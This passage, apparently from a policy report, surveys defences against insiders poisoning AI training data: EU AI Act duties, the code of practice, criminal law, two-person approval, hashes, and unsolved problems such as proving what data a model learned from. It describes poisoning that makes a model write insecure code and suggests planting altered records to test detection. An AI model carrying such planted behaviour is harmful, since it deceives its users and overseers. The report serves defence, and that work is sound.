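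The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the two articles that deal most directly with training data apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 10 requires developers to manage the data properly, including by considering where it came from. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires suitable protection against attacks, including measures to prevent and detect data poisoning where appropriate. Neither article specifies hashes or a second person's approval.

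These duties haven't taken effect yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the revised dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Under separate rules for general-purpose models, the Act requires developers of the most capable ones to provide adequate cybersecurity. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The code's security chapter is mostly about protecting a model's parameters, but its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering.

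Criminal law can also deter insiders, though its reach varies. Wang was convicted of damaging a computer information system. Banerjee and Aarne expect US prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in most cases that don't involve a foreign government. They say the law is untested against employees who use their legitimate access to corrupt a model.

### What developers promise

Developers' published security policies cover theft more than tampering. When Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the security measures were meant to make the model's parameters harder to steal. One of them required two people to authorise access. A company could also require two people to approve changes to training data. Banerjee and Aarne say that industry and government have given too little attention to protecting data and models from tampering, compared with keeping them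 secret.

The hashes in *Think Twice* are a more direct commitment because someone with the sealed list can check the files against it, but they don't show which files a training program read. A promise to use "access controls" is even less informative unless the developer says who can change approved data and whether anyone rechecks it before training.

### Problems that researchers haven't solved

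It is hard to prove that a model learned only from the approved dataset. A finished model's file stays the same, so anyone can check its hash, but the parameters change at every step of training. One option is to save the model at each step with the data used, so that an auditor can repeat part of the training and compare the results. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, saving only the parameters at 100,000 steps would take 1.4 petabytes of storage. Training runs also differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with anything, which makes an exact repeat difficult.

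Buyers have a similar problem with data from vendors. A signature can show that a file hasn't changed since the vendor signed it, but the buyer can't see who wrote each answer or whether the vendor reviewed it properly. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into records that would let a vendor prove how it handled the data. Even a complete record would be reliable only if the information first entered in it was true, and people who rent annotators' accounts could still submit poisoned work under a verified name.

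Researchers also need better ways to trace bad behaviour to its source. A developer that knows its model writes insecure code should ideally be able to find the training examples responsible. Banerjee and Aarne think this may be easier than finding every kind of poison, because the developer knows what to look for. Tracing would also make contributor records more useful, because staff would have a bad example to start from.

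There are no good measurements of how well these safeguards work against insiders. The NSA guidance and Banerjee and Aarne's paper explain why each should help, but neither estimates how many attacks it would stop. A company could start by asking a trusted employee to alter 250 harmless records without warning the data team, and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. Banerjee and Aarne recommend larger, government-organised exercises in which intelligence staff would test developers' infrastructure and private security companies would try to poison leading models.
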